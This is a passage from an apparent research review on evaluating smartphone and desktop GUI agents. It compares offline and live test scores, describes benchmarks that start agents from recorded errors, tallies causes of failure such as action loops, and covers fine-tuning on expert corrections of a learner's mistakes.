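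Six models are too few to show which test better predicts live success. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the order reverses, with an R-squared of 0.67 for the ordinary test and 0.65 for the semi-online one. Even with all six models, the 95% confidence interval for each correlation includes zero.

The choice of models matters just as much. UI-TARS-7B-SFT, which isn't among the six, averages about 76% across Qu and colleagues' offline tests, higher than any of the six, but solves only about a quarter of AndroidWorld tasks. Adding it would reduce the R-squared for ordinary offline accuracy from 0.48 to about 0.1.

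The live scores are uncertain too. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scores 47.6% in the table but 30.4% in a test by Yang and colleagues, who removed a component that summarises each step and required the model to declare that it had finished. Putting the summaries back raised the score to 39.1%. Differences like these could change the order of several models in the table.

Offline and live rankings can disagree partly because some models reason before acting. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which does, has the lowest offline accuracy of the six models but beats the larger Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct live. Qu and colleagues found that turning reasoning off often improved offline accuracy. They attribute this to the more varied choices a model makes when it reasons, which help on steps where it was unreliable but hurt on steps it already got right. But in Yang and colleagues' final 3-billion-parameter model, turning reasoning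 off reduced offline accuracy from 55.8% to 52.0% and live success from 25.2% to 18.3%. A developer who relied on offline scores could therefore underestimate the value of reasoning, or turn it off when it helps.

The semi-online test corrects one artificial feature of offline testing, the use of a history the model didn't produce. Models often do better when the history is in the form they would have produced themselves. Qu and colleagues found that GUI-Owl-7B's accuracy rose as more of its history came from its own correct steps, especially when the recent steps were its own. An ordinary offline test may therefore slightly underestimate a model that keeps choosing correct actions. But the semi-online test replaces every action that doesn't match, so the history contains no mistakes and the test can't measure what happens after a wrong tap.

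### When live success is higher

Offline scores can also understate live success, especially when they require a model to match every step of a task. In one sample of 419 recordings, GUI-Owl-7B matched every step in 23.6% of tasks, according to Qu and colleagues' figures, far below its 66.4% success on AndroidWorld. The tasks are different, so the size of the gap means little, but live success can be higher because an agent can take another route or correct an error, whereas one unusual choice fails a recording.

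*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an offline test and a live test for popular Chinese apps. The offline test measures the share of steps and the share of whole tasks that an agent gets right. The live test runs the agent on real Android phones, and several vision-language models score the complete attempt. An agent that opens the wrong page, goes back and finishes the task could fail the offline test but pass the live one.

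Zeng and colleagues report offline results for the version of UItron trained by supervised fine-tuning, but live results for a version that also had reinforcement learning. Comparing the two needs some care, because the extra training could explain a higher live score.

### Tests that accept several routes

An offline test can accept more valid actions if it combines several demonstrations of the same task into a graph, with screens as points and demonstrated actions as arrows between them. In the dark theme example, one arrow from the Settings page leads to Display and another leads to search. If the model taps the search bar, the test can follow that arrow and check what the model types next, whereas an ordinary test would show it the Display page.

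*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs made from human demonstrations for 119 phone tasks. The requests came from older adults, who often describe a problem instead of naming an action, as in "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." A person could fix this with the volume buttons or in the phone's settings, so a test that accepted only one route would be particularly unfair. Qu and colleagues point to MobiBench, another offline test for phone agents that allows several paths.

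A graph still gives credit only for recorded routes. Like a single recording, it has no next screen to show if the model mistakenly opens a page that no demonstrator visited. Demonstrators could record some common mistakes and ways to correct them, but they would have to guess which mistakes the model will make. Graphs can therefore reduce the number of valid actions that go uncredited, but they help much less with the new situations that a model's errors create.

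ElderBench can't show whether graph scores predict live success better than ordinary step accuracy, because its live test uses a separate set of 130 tasks in other apps. Zhan and colleagues chose offline testing for tasks such as payments and ride-hailing, where a live test could expose private information or give different results from day to day.

The live scores also contain some error, because a vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. Its verdicts matched human ones on 93% of the attempts that people checked, all by one agent. That rate amounts to about nine disagreements in 130 tasks. A proper comparison would require running the same models on the same tasks in both tests and having people check the live results.

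## What happens when an agent is started from a known error

A live success rate doesn't measure recovery, which is how often an agent completes a task after an error has changed the phone or the history. For example, an agent that makes a serious mistake in 30% of tasks and never recovers can have the same 70% success rate as one that makes a serious mistake in 60% of tasks and recovers half the time.

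Waiting for errors to happen is also a slow way to study recovery. Errors arise by chance, so finding each one takes a full attempt, and better agents make fewer of them. The few errors a good agent makes may be unusually hard to fix, so comparing how often agents recover from their own errors would be unfair. Starting every agent from the same error is fairer.

### Restoring a recorded mistake

AndroidFlux, which Lim and colleagues released in October 2026, is a test of this kind built on AndroidWorld's tasks. Each case begins with a recorded attempt by one agent, called the source agent. The researchers find the first error that an agent could still correct, then restore the phone to one of four points:

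- just before the error
- just after the error
- after the error and a good next action
- after the error and a bad next action

Another agent takes over and uses the remaining steps to try to finish the task. An attempt succeeds only if it passes AndroidWorld's usual check, so undoing the mistake without finishing the task counts as a failure. An agent's first action from a given error is labelled "good" if its attempt went on to succeed and "bad" if the attempt failed. These labels are approximate, because an attempt can start well and fail later.

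To restore a state, the researchers restarted the task with the same names, numbers and other details and replayed the source agent's actions. Replay sometimes failed. For example, some Android screens list recently used apps first, so the same tap can open a different app if earlier tasks changed the order. When replay failed, the researchers rebuilt the state by hand and saved a snapshot of the emulator.

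The new agent also receives the source agent's history, rewritten in the new agent's usual format. Each past step becomes a short statement of the action, without the reason for it or any mention of an error. The history therefore looks like the new agent's own ordinary progress.

AndroidFlux has two sets of cases. For the human-verified set, people went step by step through 672 attempts by six source models on 112 tasks and marked the first error in each. The set includes one attempt for each of 80 tasks. Replay could restore 65 of these attempts, and the other 15 needed a snapshot. The model-verified set has 312 cases from 21 source models, all restored by replay. Gemini Flash 3.0, a large Google model, proposed errors from the screenshots and actions, then rechecked each one. When Lim and colleagues compared this method with human labels, 90.8% of the steps it marked were errors, but it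 found only about half of all errors. They accepted the missed errors because a false label would start every agent from the wrong place.

In the human-verified set, 35 of the 80 errors were wrong choices that led away from the goal, such as moving a calendar forward to November when the right date, 29 October, was already on the screen. Another 27 were slips in carrying out a sound plan, such as entering 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35. The other 18 were repeats of an action that had already failed, such as swiping again on a list that hadn't moved.

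### Before and after the error

The table shows success rates, in percent, for six small models. "From scratch" means an ordinary attempt at the same tasks.

| Model | 65 replayed human-verified cases: before error | After error | 312 model-verified cases: from scratch | Before error | After error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 23.1 | 12.3 | 22.1 | 27.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.7 | 21.5 | 38.5 | 40.7 | 32.4 |
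| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.9 | 24.6 | 49.0 | 36.9 | 29.5 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 40.0 | 30.8 | 46.2 | 41.4 | 31.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 41.5 | 24.6 | 56.7 | 40.4 | 27.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 47.7 | 36.9 | 62.5 | 49.7 | 44.2 |

All six models did worse after the error in both sets, but the size of each drop is uncertain. Qwen3-VL-8B's fall from 33.9% to 24.6% is a difference of six cases, and in four repeat runs it recovered from between 13 and 18 of the 65 errors. Chance is much less likely to have produced a drop for every model in both sets.

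More surprisingly, Qwen3-VL-8B failed about two-thirds of the replayed cases even when it started before the error. Undoing the error raised its success rate by only nine points. These cases are difficult because each one starts the new agent where another agent was about to go wrong. Many of the agents probably made the same mistake or a different one soon afterwards.

On the model-verified cases, taking over just before the error was harder than starting from scratch for four of the six models and slightly easier for the two smallest, even though part of the task was already done. GUI-Owl-7B scored 16 points lower when it took over another agent's correct work, and a further 13 points lower when that work included the error. It may work less well from a history it didn't produce, the source agent may have taken a route it would have avoided, and it had fewer steps left. The benchmark can't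 separate these explanations, but they all suggest that the after-error scores understate how well an agent would recover from an error in its own attempt.

### How recovery relates to ordinary success

Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery is only partly correlated with success from scratch. Across the 32 systems with both scores on the human-verified tasks, the correlation is fairly high, at about 0.8, but much of it comes from the contrast between very weak and very strong systems. Among the ten systems that completed between 40 and 47 of the 80 tasks from scratch, recoveries ranged from 21 to 43 and were almost unrelated to their scores from scratch.

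GUI-Owl-32B completed 43 tasks from scratch but only 21 after the error, while Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 41 from scratch and 43 after the error. Larger models don't always recover better. The 2-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5 recovered in 32 cases and the 32-billion-parameter version in 26. An ordinary AndroidWorld score can therefore rule out a very weak agent, but it is little help in predicting which of two decent agents will cope better with a mistake.

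### Reasoning and extra checking

Results are mixed on whether an agent recovers better when it writes out its reasoning before each action. Doing so could let it compare the screen with what it had intended. This table gives success rates on the 80 human-verified tasks, in percent.

| Model | After error, no reasoning | After error, with reasoning | From scratch, no reasoning | From scratch, with reasoning |
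|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.8 | 16.3 | 41.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.0 | 17.5 | 36.3 | 11.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 40.0 | 30.0 | 56.3 | 41.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 32.5 | 37.5 | 56.3 | 62.5 |

Lim and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only when the model has learned to reason through reinforcement learning on screen tasks. The larger GUI-Owl-1.5 fits this account, as does OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, whose recovery rate rose from 27.5% to 45.0% with reasoning. The smaller GUI-Owl-1.5 doesn't fit, because its recovery rate fell by ten points. For all four models in the table, reasoning changed the success rate from scratch in the same direction as the recovery rate. Reasoning seems to make a model better or worse at phone tasks in general, with little sign of a separate effect on recovery.

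Software built around a model can make a much larger difference. MobileRun, a framework that adds steps for reassessing the screen and revising the plan, raised Gemini Flash 3.0's recovery rate on the human-verified cases from 27.5% to 67.5%. Gemini's success rate from scratch rose by almost as much, from 40.0% to 78.8%, so the benefit was not limited to recovery. Without MobileRun, turning off Gemini's reasoning raised its recovery rate to 41.3%.

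On the model-verified cases, the small model GUI-Owl-7B recovered 27.2% of the time alone and 45.2% of the time in a framework called Mobile-Agent-v3, while its success from scratch rose by only seven percentage points. On the human-verified tasks, the framework helped more from scratch than after an error, so the results don't consistently show a specific improvement in recovery.

### Going back or supplying the right action

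One way to help an agent that has made a mistake is to rewind the phone and history to just before the error and let the agent try again. Another is to leave the error in place and supply one good action. Lim and colleagues measured the value of rewinding as the difference in success between starting before the error and starting after it. To measure the value of a supplied action, they compared success after a good action with success after a bad one.

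The better remedy depended on how early the error came. The figures are percentage points, averaged over 18 agents on the model-verified cases.

| Steps before the error | Gain from rewinding | Gain from a good action over a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 8.8 | −1.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 7 or more | 3.4 | 5.9 |

Lim and colleagues suggest that an agent with little history can easily make a fresh attempt, while an agent deep into a task mainly needs the one action that gets it back on track. Between the earliest and latest errors, the balance shifted 12.2 points towards supplying an action (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8), and it shifted this way for 17 of the 18 agents.

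This is good evidence that rewinding loses its advantage later in a task. The evidence that a supplied action is better than rewinding for late errors is weak, because it leads by only 2.4 points. The two gains also have different baselines. Some of the apparent benefit of a good action may be the harm done by a bad one, and a fairer comparison would be with an agent that chooses its own next action.

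Rewinding also worked well on desktop computers. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, took tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed and let it try again, either from the beginning or from a step within its failed attempt. Resuming from a step within the attempt, even one picked at random, was more successful than starting over, and the advantage was largest when the agent had few retries.

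Researchers can rewind an emulator, but people usually can't rewind their phones, and rewinding wouldn't unsend a message. The agent would have to restore the earlier state itself, by pressing "back", deleting text or reversing a setting change. Bang and colleagues found that agents rarely did this when they carried on from an error. When a separate recovery step told the model which earlier state to restore, its success at restoring that state rose more than tenfold. The models could often undo their actions but seldom tried to. The test is strict, though, because it gives no credit to an agent that fixes a mistake by going forward.

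Supplying a good action requires knowing which action is good, and a small model's own probabilities are a poor guide to that after an error. Lim and colleagues tested five small models on 100 pairs of actions, 72 of them from states that followed an error. Twelve agents continued from each action, and the better action was the one from which more agents finished the task. The models gave the better action a higher probability in 52% to 60% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The same models scored 68% to 75% on more ordinary pairs, where the worse action was an artificially altered version of a correct one.

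### Noticing the error

An agent may fail to recover because it doesn't notice the error, or because it notices but can't fix it. AndroidFlux doesn't distinguish these two causes, but *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates them with GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark for desktop computers.

The test has 1,216 cases, drawn from failed attempts by 12 agents. Experts found the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The agent being tested takes control 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps after the error and receives the original agent's history, converted to the format it normally uses. A vision-language model judges from the tested agent's first written thought whether that agent has recognised the error. On a sample of 200 judgements, the model agreed with people at least 96% of the time.

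| Model | Success after 0 steps | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 | Recognised the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 46.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1% | 38.7% | 30.0% | 25.0% | Not reported |

The longer an error had gone uncorrected, the less often agents recovered. Bu and colleagues suggest that the computer has moved further from the goal by then and that the extra wrong steps in the history mislead the agent. The first column needs some caution, because the paper describes it in one place as the state just after the error and in another as a correct start. But even without that column, success fell by about a third between one step and five for every model in the table.

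GUI-Owl-7B almost never mentioned the error, yet it completed 15.6% of tasks one step later. It must sometimes have corrected or worked around the error without mentioning it, so the recognition score misses some useful behaviour.

Recognising an error isn't enough to recover from it. GPT 5.1, a large OpenAI model, recognised about a third of errors both when it worked alone and when a 7-billion-parameter model located the buttons for it. But it was much worse at acting on what it recognised when it worked alone. When started one step after the error, it completed 16.5% of tasks alone and 44.2% with the smaller model.

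Recovery also depends on the kind of error. Averaged over five agents, the success rate was 45% after a typing error and 43% after a click on the wrong button, but 13% after working on the wrong file or part of a document and 17% after misunderstanding the task. AndroidFlux shows a similar pattern on phones, where errors were easier to recover from when they came from source models that more often made slips in carrying out a sound plan than from models that more often chose the wrong route. An agent can usually fix a slip by redoing one step, but to recover from a wrong choice it first has to reject a plan that looks like normal progress in its history.

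*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker link between noticing an error and recovering from it in longer desktop tasks. Six agents resumed their own failed attempts up to 25 steps after an error, without being warned about it. They succeeded in 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised a problem and 12.2% of the runs in which they didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

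The errors in these tasks also took a median of 17 steps to become evident. The open models that Hu and colleagues tested have at least 32 billion parameters, and the tasks are much longer than most phone tasks, so the figures don't apply directly to small phone agents. But they suggest that training a model to report that something is wrong won't help much unless it also learns what to do next.

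### Another agent's history

In ordinary use, an agent recovers from its own mistakes, with a history it produced itself. AndroidFlux and GUI-RobustEval mostly give the agent a history that it didn't produce. This matters because a bad history can hurt the agent's performance even when the device is in the same state.

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) tests how well agents that type commands into a terminal recover from errors. Letta, a company that builds AI agents, gave stronger models tasks that a weak model had failed. Every run started with the files and settings left by the failed attempt. Some runs included no history, some a summary of the earlier actions, and some the full list. The models did best with no history and worst with the full list, even though the list included the actions that had gone wrong.

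Deleting older history helped in the running-total task from Sinha and colleagues, where models stayed accurate for longer when they saw only the most recent turns. But that task requires only the latest total. A phone agent with no record of its earlier steps may add the same contact twice.

An agent doesn't necessarily recover more easily when it works from its own history. In the replayed cases of AndroidFlux, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B recovered from none of their own 19 errors, but from 7 and 8, respectively, of the 17 made by Gemini Flash 3.0. A model's own errors tend to occur where it is weak, so it may make the same mistake again. That effect could easily outweigh any benefit of a familiar history, and the test can't separate the two because the source of the history and the difficulty of the error change together. A cleaner test would keep the phone in the same state and vary only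 the history.

### What this means for behaviour cloning

Rewinding in AndroidFlux, which returns the agent to the correct path, is close to a direct test of self-induced shift. It raised the six small models' success by 6 to 17 points on the replayed cases, so a mistake makes the rest of the task harder, as the theory predicts. But most of these models' attempts failed even when they started before the error, so a single mistake by the source agent explains only a minority of the failures.

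It is less clear how much of the weakness comes from behaviour cloning. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents trained with reinforcement learning on screen tasks are far more robust than agents trained by imitation. The model in their test closest to a cloned one is UI-TARS-7B-SFT, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning. It recovered in only 13.5% of the model-verified cases, but it completed only 19.2% of the same tasks from scratch. Its score after the error was 70% of its score from scratch, about the same as for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (71%) and higher than for GUI-Owl-7B (48%), both of which were trained with reinforcement learning. UI-TARS-7B-SFT is a weak phone agent, and these figures don't show that it is especially weak at recovery.

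The models also differ in their starting weights, size, training data and input format, and any of these could affect recovery. The general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B also does worse after an error, so the problem isn't confined to models fine-tuned on clean phone demonstrations. To find out what cloning contributes, researchers would have to start from one model and change only the examples it is trained on.

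## What records of failed attempts reveal

Researchers sort records of failed attempts by cause to find out which errors agents make most often. Tests that start agents from a known error show how well they recover from it, but not how common it is. The results of sorting depend heavily on who sorts the records, which models made the attempts and what counts as a cause.

### Failures on real phones

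For the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, researchers at Alibaba reviewed every failed attempt by Qwen 3.7 Plus on two sets of everyday tasks, run on physical phones with live apps and accounts. Qwen 3.7 Plus is a large general-purpose model, with 397 billion parameters (17 billion active at a time), and was not trained purely by behaviour cloning.

The researchers gave each failure one main cause:

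| Main cause | Share of failures | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the screen | 24.7% | Takes grey placeholder text for real text and keeps trying to delete it |
| Not finding a function | 19.5% | Revisits the same few pages |
| Pop-ups and blocked pages | 18.2% | Follows an advertisement or keeps retrying a blocked route |
| Action loops | 14.3% | Repeats a failed action or alternates between two screens |
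| Scroll wheels, sliders and date pickers | 9.1% | Overshoots in both directions |
| Losing track of progress | 6.5% | Redoes finished parts of the task |
| Other | 7.7% | Stops too early, for example |

Misread screens, pop-ups and awkward controls together account for 52.0% of failures, compared with 14.3% for loops. The loop figure covers only failures where a loop was the main cause. Several other categories also include repetition, such as repeated attempts to delete placeholder text, so the share of failures with some repetition is probably higher.

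The report gives no count of failures. If each task ran once, the model's success rates imply at most about 180 failures, so the loop figure represents about 26 attempts or fewer.

The researchers blame a lack of training on real phones. Simulated apps respond predictably, so a model rarely has to learn what to do when a tap fails. Their explanation is plausible, but the review doesn't include the same model's failures on simulated phones, so it can't show that these problems are more common on real ones.

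### Slow decisions and a missing pizza

The second set, from *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has 350 tasks in 94 closed-source apps, such as shopping and food delivery apps, whose internal data a checking program can't read. Sui and colleagues tested 12 models and sorted all the failures of six of them by hand, about 1,160 attempts judging by the success rates. Only one of the six, the 8-billion-parameter Step-GUI-8B, is known to be small. They describe the main types of failure but don't report how common each was.

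The three general-purpose models failed largely because they were slow. Some attempts reached the 40-minute limit, and in others the screen changed between the model's decision and its tap. In one example, an AI-generated answer appeared and pushed a list down, so a tap meant for a cinema landed on something else. The model had chosen correctly, so more accurate imitation wouldn't have helped. A small model running slowly on a phone could have the same problem.

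The three models specialised for operating screens were faster but made worse decisions. They got stuck in loops, and their perception could get worse under the agent prompt, which includes the list of possible actions, the history and other instructions. In one case, the task was to select pizza, but there was none on the screen. The model correctly said there was no pizza when asked a plain question about the screenshot, but it tapped scrambled eggs with tomato when given the same screenshot with the agent prompt.

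Sui and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. Still, the example is a reason to interpret other failure counts carefully, because a model that taps the wrong item may still be able to recognise the right one.

### Where an 8-billion-parameter model goes wrong

In *MobileWeave*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest error counts for a small model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, mostly on a larger model's successful attempts in simulated apps, and ran the fine-tuned model twice on AndroidWorld and AndroidLab. They then used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to label the earliest error in each failed attempt that the fine-tuned model never corrected.

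| Earliest uncorrected error | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task or planning badly | 42 | 47 |
| Not locating or operating the right element | 36 | 22 |
| Wrong or missing detail, such as a date | 11 | 15 |
| Not reaching the right function | 8 | 17 |
| **All failures** | **97 of 232 attempts** | **101 of 276 attempts** |

Planning and visual errors account for 80% of failures on AndroidWorld and 68% on AndroidLab. Most failures therefore began with a mistake about what to do or where to tap, and a model that made fewer of these mistakes would need to recover less often.

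The counts don't measure how much poor recovery contributed to failures, though, because the labelling scheme has no category for it. The scheme labels only errors that the model didn't correct. In one AndroidLab task, the original Qwen3-VL-8B set an alarm for 10:30 AM instead of PM. It later reopened the time picker to fix this, but pressed OK without changing anything. This attempt is labelled as a wrong detail, although the model also failed to recover from its error.

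To check the labels, two of the researchers independently sorted 50 failures. One agreed with GPT-6 Astra on 94% of them and the other on 96%, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 90%. This suggests the labels are consistent, although all 50 failures came from a third benchmark, MobileWorld.

### Comparing failures with successes

Finding which behaviours are linked to failure requires comparing failed attempts with successful ones, because both may contain the same behaviours. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined both in *How GUI Agents Fail*. Their benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten apps on physical phones. Each of eleven models attempted every task twice, once with a short instruction and once with detailed steps, making 3,718 attempts in total.

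Many tests of an agent's progress check only milestones, such as whether it reached the search results. GraceBench also measures what happens between milestones. The researchers mapped 2,909 screens and the actions that connect them, then marked the routes to each goal. AI models compared a video of each action with this map and labelled the step as on the path, off the path, returning to it, or having no effect.

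About 65% of failed attempts contained a loop, compared with 21% of successful ones under detailed instructions and 27% under short ones. About one in six attempts with a loop succeeded, compared with just over half of those without. A loop is a strong warning sign of failure, but it may not be the cause, because a difficult task can produce both.

Success didn't mean that an attempt had gone smoothly, either. Of the successful attempts, 51% contained a loop or a departure from the path.

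Two of the eleven models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, are small. UI-TARS-1.5-7B spent about half its steps off the path and completed only 10% of tasks with detailed instructions and 15% with short ones. Yet it returned to the path after about 80% of its departures, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B did so after about 82%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful model, returned after only 56% to 58%.

This doesn't show that the small models are better at recovery, because each model was dealing with its own mistakes. Even when the agent returned to the path after every departure, as it did in 1,301 attempts, it finished the task only 31% of the time.

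In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people checked the AI labels on a sample of 3,487 steps and mostly agreed with them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. But no one checked the labels for the two small models, whose attempts were left out of the sample because their videos were unavailable.

### How common loops are

Estimates of how often agents get stuck differ widely. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) classified failed AndroidWorld attempts with an automatic tool and found that repeated steps were the main problem in 36% of them. Some agents performed the same action 30 to 50 times in a row, with identical reasoning each time. The table compares the 36% figure with other counts, including the first errors that Lim and colleagues identified for their recovery test.

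| Study | Who or what labelled | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* | Researchers | Loop as the main cause of failure | 14% |
| Lim and colleagues, 80 attempts | People | First error repeats a failed action | 23% |
| *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* | Automatic tool | Repetition as the main cause of failure | 36% |
| Lim and colleagues, 312 attempts | Gemini Flash 3.0 | First error repeats a failed action | 47% |
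| Zhang and colleagues, 2,424 failures | AI models | Any loop in a failed attempt | 65% |

The definition of repetition explains part of the range, since an attempt can contain a loop that is neither its first error nor the main cause of failure. The percentage also depends on which models are included. In the larger set from Lim and colleagues, 72 of the 312 attempts came from Gemini Flash, and 76% of those were cases of repetition. Excluding Gemini Flash lowers the overall share of repetition from 47% to about 38%. No single percentage applies to phone agents in general, and none of these figures is specific to small models trained by imitation.

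Some studies avoid part of the problem with labels. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) lets its AI judges attribute one failure to both planning and tapping, and instructs them to treat a suspected fault in the success checker as a hypothesis. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026), two researchers reviewed every step of successful and failed attempts, which captures errors that the agent later corrected.

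### One loop, step by step

He et al. document a short loop that the original Qwen3-VL-8B entered when asked to change the home time zone to Tokyo in the Clock app.

1. At step 2, it opens the page that shows world clocks.
2. At step 3, it taps the card for the home time zone, expecting to edit it. The card has no edit function, so nothing opens.
3. At step 4, the screen is the same, but the history now includes the tap. The model taps the card again.
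4. By step 6, it has tapped the card four times. The history is longer, and the screen still hasn't changed.
5. At step 7, it taps the word "Home" instead.
6. At step 8, it stops, with the time zone unchanged.

The fine-tuned model made the same mistake at first, tapping the card twice, but then opened Settings from the menu and selected Tokyo. The official label for the failed attempt is "function navigation failure", so someone counting only the labels would miss the loop.

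An agent can also recover after repeating an ineffective action many times. In a reading app, the fine-tuned model swiped six times without moving the reading position, then dragged the progress handle and completed the task. *ProBench* would have counted this attempt as a failure, because it stops an attempt after five identical actions in a row.

### Why an agent repeats itself

He and colleagues blame missing recovery examples for the loops they saw after fine-tuning. They had discarded training attempts that got stuck, so no example showed how to recover. That can't fully explain the Tokyo loop, because the original model had never trained on this data, although its earlier training may also have lacked recovery examples.

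Alternatively, the model may copy its last action from the history, a form of causal confusion. Or it may misread the screen and keep identifying the card as the link to the time-zone settings. All three explanations would produce the same repeated tap, so a record of the loop isn't enough to tell which is correct.

The history-editing test for copying would also work here. It would restore the phone to its state after the fourth tap and replace the failed taps in the history with different, harmless actions. A second run would leave the history unchanged and ask the model whether the card opens the time-zone settings.

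| Explanation | With the failed taps replaced | When asked about the card |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from history | Taps the card less often | Answers correctly |
| Misreading the screen | Taps the card as often | Answers wrongly |
| Missing recovery examples | Taps the card as often | Answers correctly |

The question should come with the full agent prompt, since the pizza example shows that a model can answer correctly without it and still choose the wrong action. The test would also need cases where repeating an action is right, such as scrolling through a long list, because otherwise a model could score well just by avoiding repetition.

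*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) has a suitable scale for scoring the next action. An agent gets 2 points if it acknowledges that it is repeating itself and tries something else, 1 if it changes course without mentioning the repetition, and 0 if it keeps repeating. If agents get stuck mainly because their training data lacks examples of escaping from loops, adding such examples should raise these scores even in unfamiliar apps.

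## What changes when training includes the model's own mistakes

If small agents recover badly because their training data lacks mistakes, adding mistakes to the data should help. Researchers have done this in several ways, and most report higher success rates. But success also depends on how often an agent makes mistakes, so it can rise without any change in recovery. If an agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction m of tasks and recovers from a fraction r of those mistakes, its success rate is

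1 − m + m × r

Training can raise this by lowering m or raising r. To tell which happened, researchers have to start the agent from known errors before and after training, and few have done so.

### Broader demonstrations

The simplest change is to add demonstrations, usually by a stronger model instead of a person. *OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) created about 2,800 tasks and 34,000 training steps in 20 Android apps. Fine-tuning on this data raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 25.5% to 51.7% on AndroidWorld and Qwen3-VL-8B from 47.6% to 64.7%. The data combines new tasks with corrections of a model's errors, and the paper also tests each separately.

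The tasks come from exploring the apps:

1. A program taps and types at random in each app, ten steps at a time.
2. It merges matching screens from different sessions into a map of the app.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, describes what each element on each screen does.
4. For a chosen screen, Gemini receives descriptions of that screen, its neighbours and 30 related functions elsewhere in the app. It then writes tasks that combine them.
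5. A filter removes unclear, unreasonable and duplicate tasks.

Cheng and colleagues tested demonstrations alone by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,500 of Gemini's attempts at the tasks. Qwen's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 25.5% to 44.8%. The data contained none of Qwen's own mistakes, so most of the gain didn't depend on them.

Imitation on a larger scale can achieve higher success rates. In *Training Open Models for Agentic Phone Use*, Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B on about 950,000 steps from real apps and from mock apps built to resemble them. Their model, PhoneBuddy-4B-SFT, completed 60.3% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 11.4% for AppVLM after cloning, though PhoneBuddy also started from a newer model. On real phones, it completed 36.7% of 150 tasks.

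### How familiar the test tasks are

OpenMobile's training tasks use AndroidWorld's own apps, but Cheng and colleagues kept the test instructions out of the data. To check for overlap, they scored how similar in meaning each synthetic instruction was to the test instructions, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Only 3.5% scored above 0.7.

The overlap looks larger when we start from the test instructions. Of the first 64 in the paper's list, 20 have a synthetic counterpart that scores above 0.7. In one test task, the agent must delete duplicate recipes from the Broccoli app and leave one copy of each. In the closest training task, it must do the same with the recipe for baked cod.

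Removing the 10% of training tasks most similar to the test made little difference to performance. Removing the most similar 40% hurt noticeably more than removing a random 40%. Cheng and colleagues argue that the larger cut removed core functions of the apps from the training data, so the model never learned to use them. If they are right, the model does better because it has practised in the relevant apps, not because it has memorised the answers.

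The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 43.5% to 51.5% on AndroidLab and from 9.4% to 17.7% on MobileWorld, so some of what it learned carries over to other apps. But the advantage over other training data doesn't always carry over. The OpenMobile version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 51.7% on AndroidWorld, whose apps it practised in, compared with 27.2% for ScaleCUA-7B, which also starts from Qwen2.5-VL. The OpenMobile version also leads on MobileWorld, with 14.8% against 7.7%, but trails on AndroidLab, with 22.7% against 30.0%.

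### Corrections after the learner's errors

OpenMobile's second ingredient puts the learner's mistakes into the data and has an expert correct them:

1. The learner, an early fine-tuned version of the model, starts the task.
2. After each step, Gemini examines the recent actions and the last two screenshots, and judges whether the learner has gone off course.
3. If it has, Gemini takes over for at least three steps, using its own diagnosis of what went wrong.
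4. The learner then continues. Gemini can step in at most twice per attempt.
5. Fine-tuning uses only Gemini's actions as targets, but keeps the learner's errors in the history.

Step 5 lets the model see a mistake without learning to make it. The method resembles DAgger, except that the expert carries out the correction instead of only naming the right action. DAgger also collects new data as the learner changes. The mistakes in OpenMobile come from one early version of the model, so they may not be the ones the final model makes.

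Cheng and colleagues compared four ways of collecting 1,500 attempts to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They checked 50 attempts of each kind by hand and counted recoveries, meaning steps where the agent notices the previous mistake and tries to correct it.

| Who acts while collecting data | Recoveries per attempt | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 0.42 | 44.8% |
| Learner only, keeping its successes | 0.10 | 33.8% |
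| Random switching when the two disagree | 0.64 | 45.1% |
| Expert steps in after an error | 1.56 | 48.3% |

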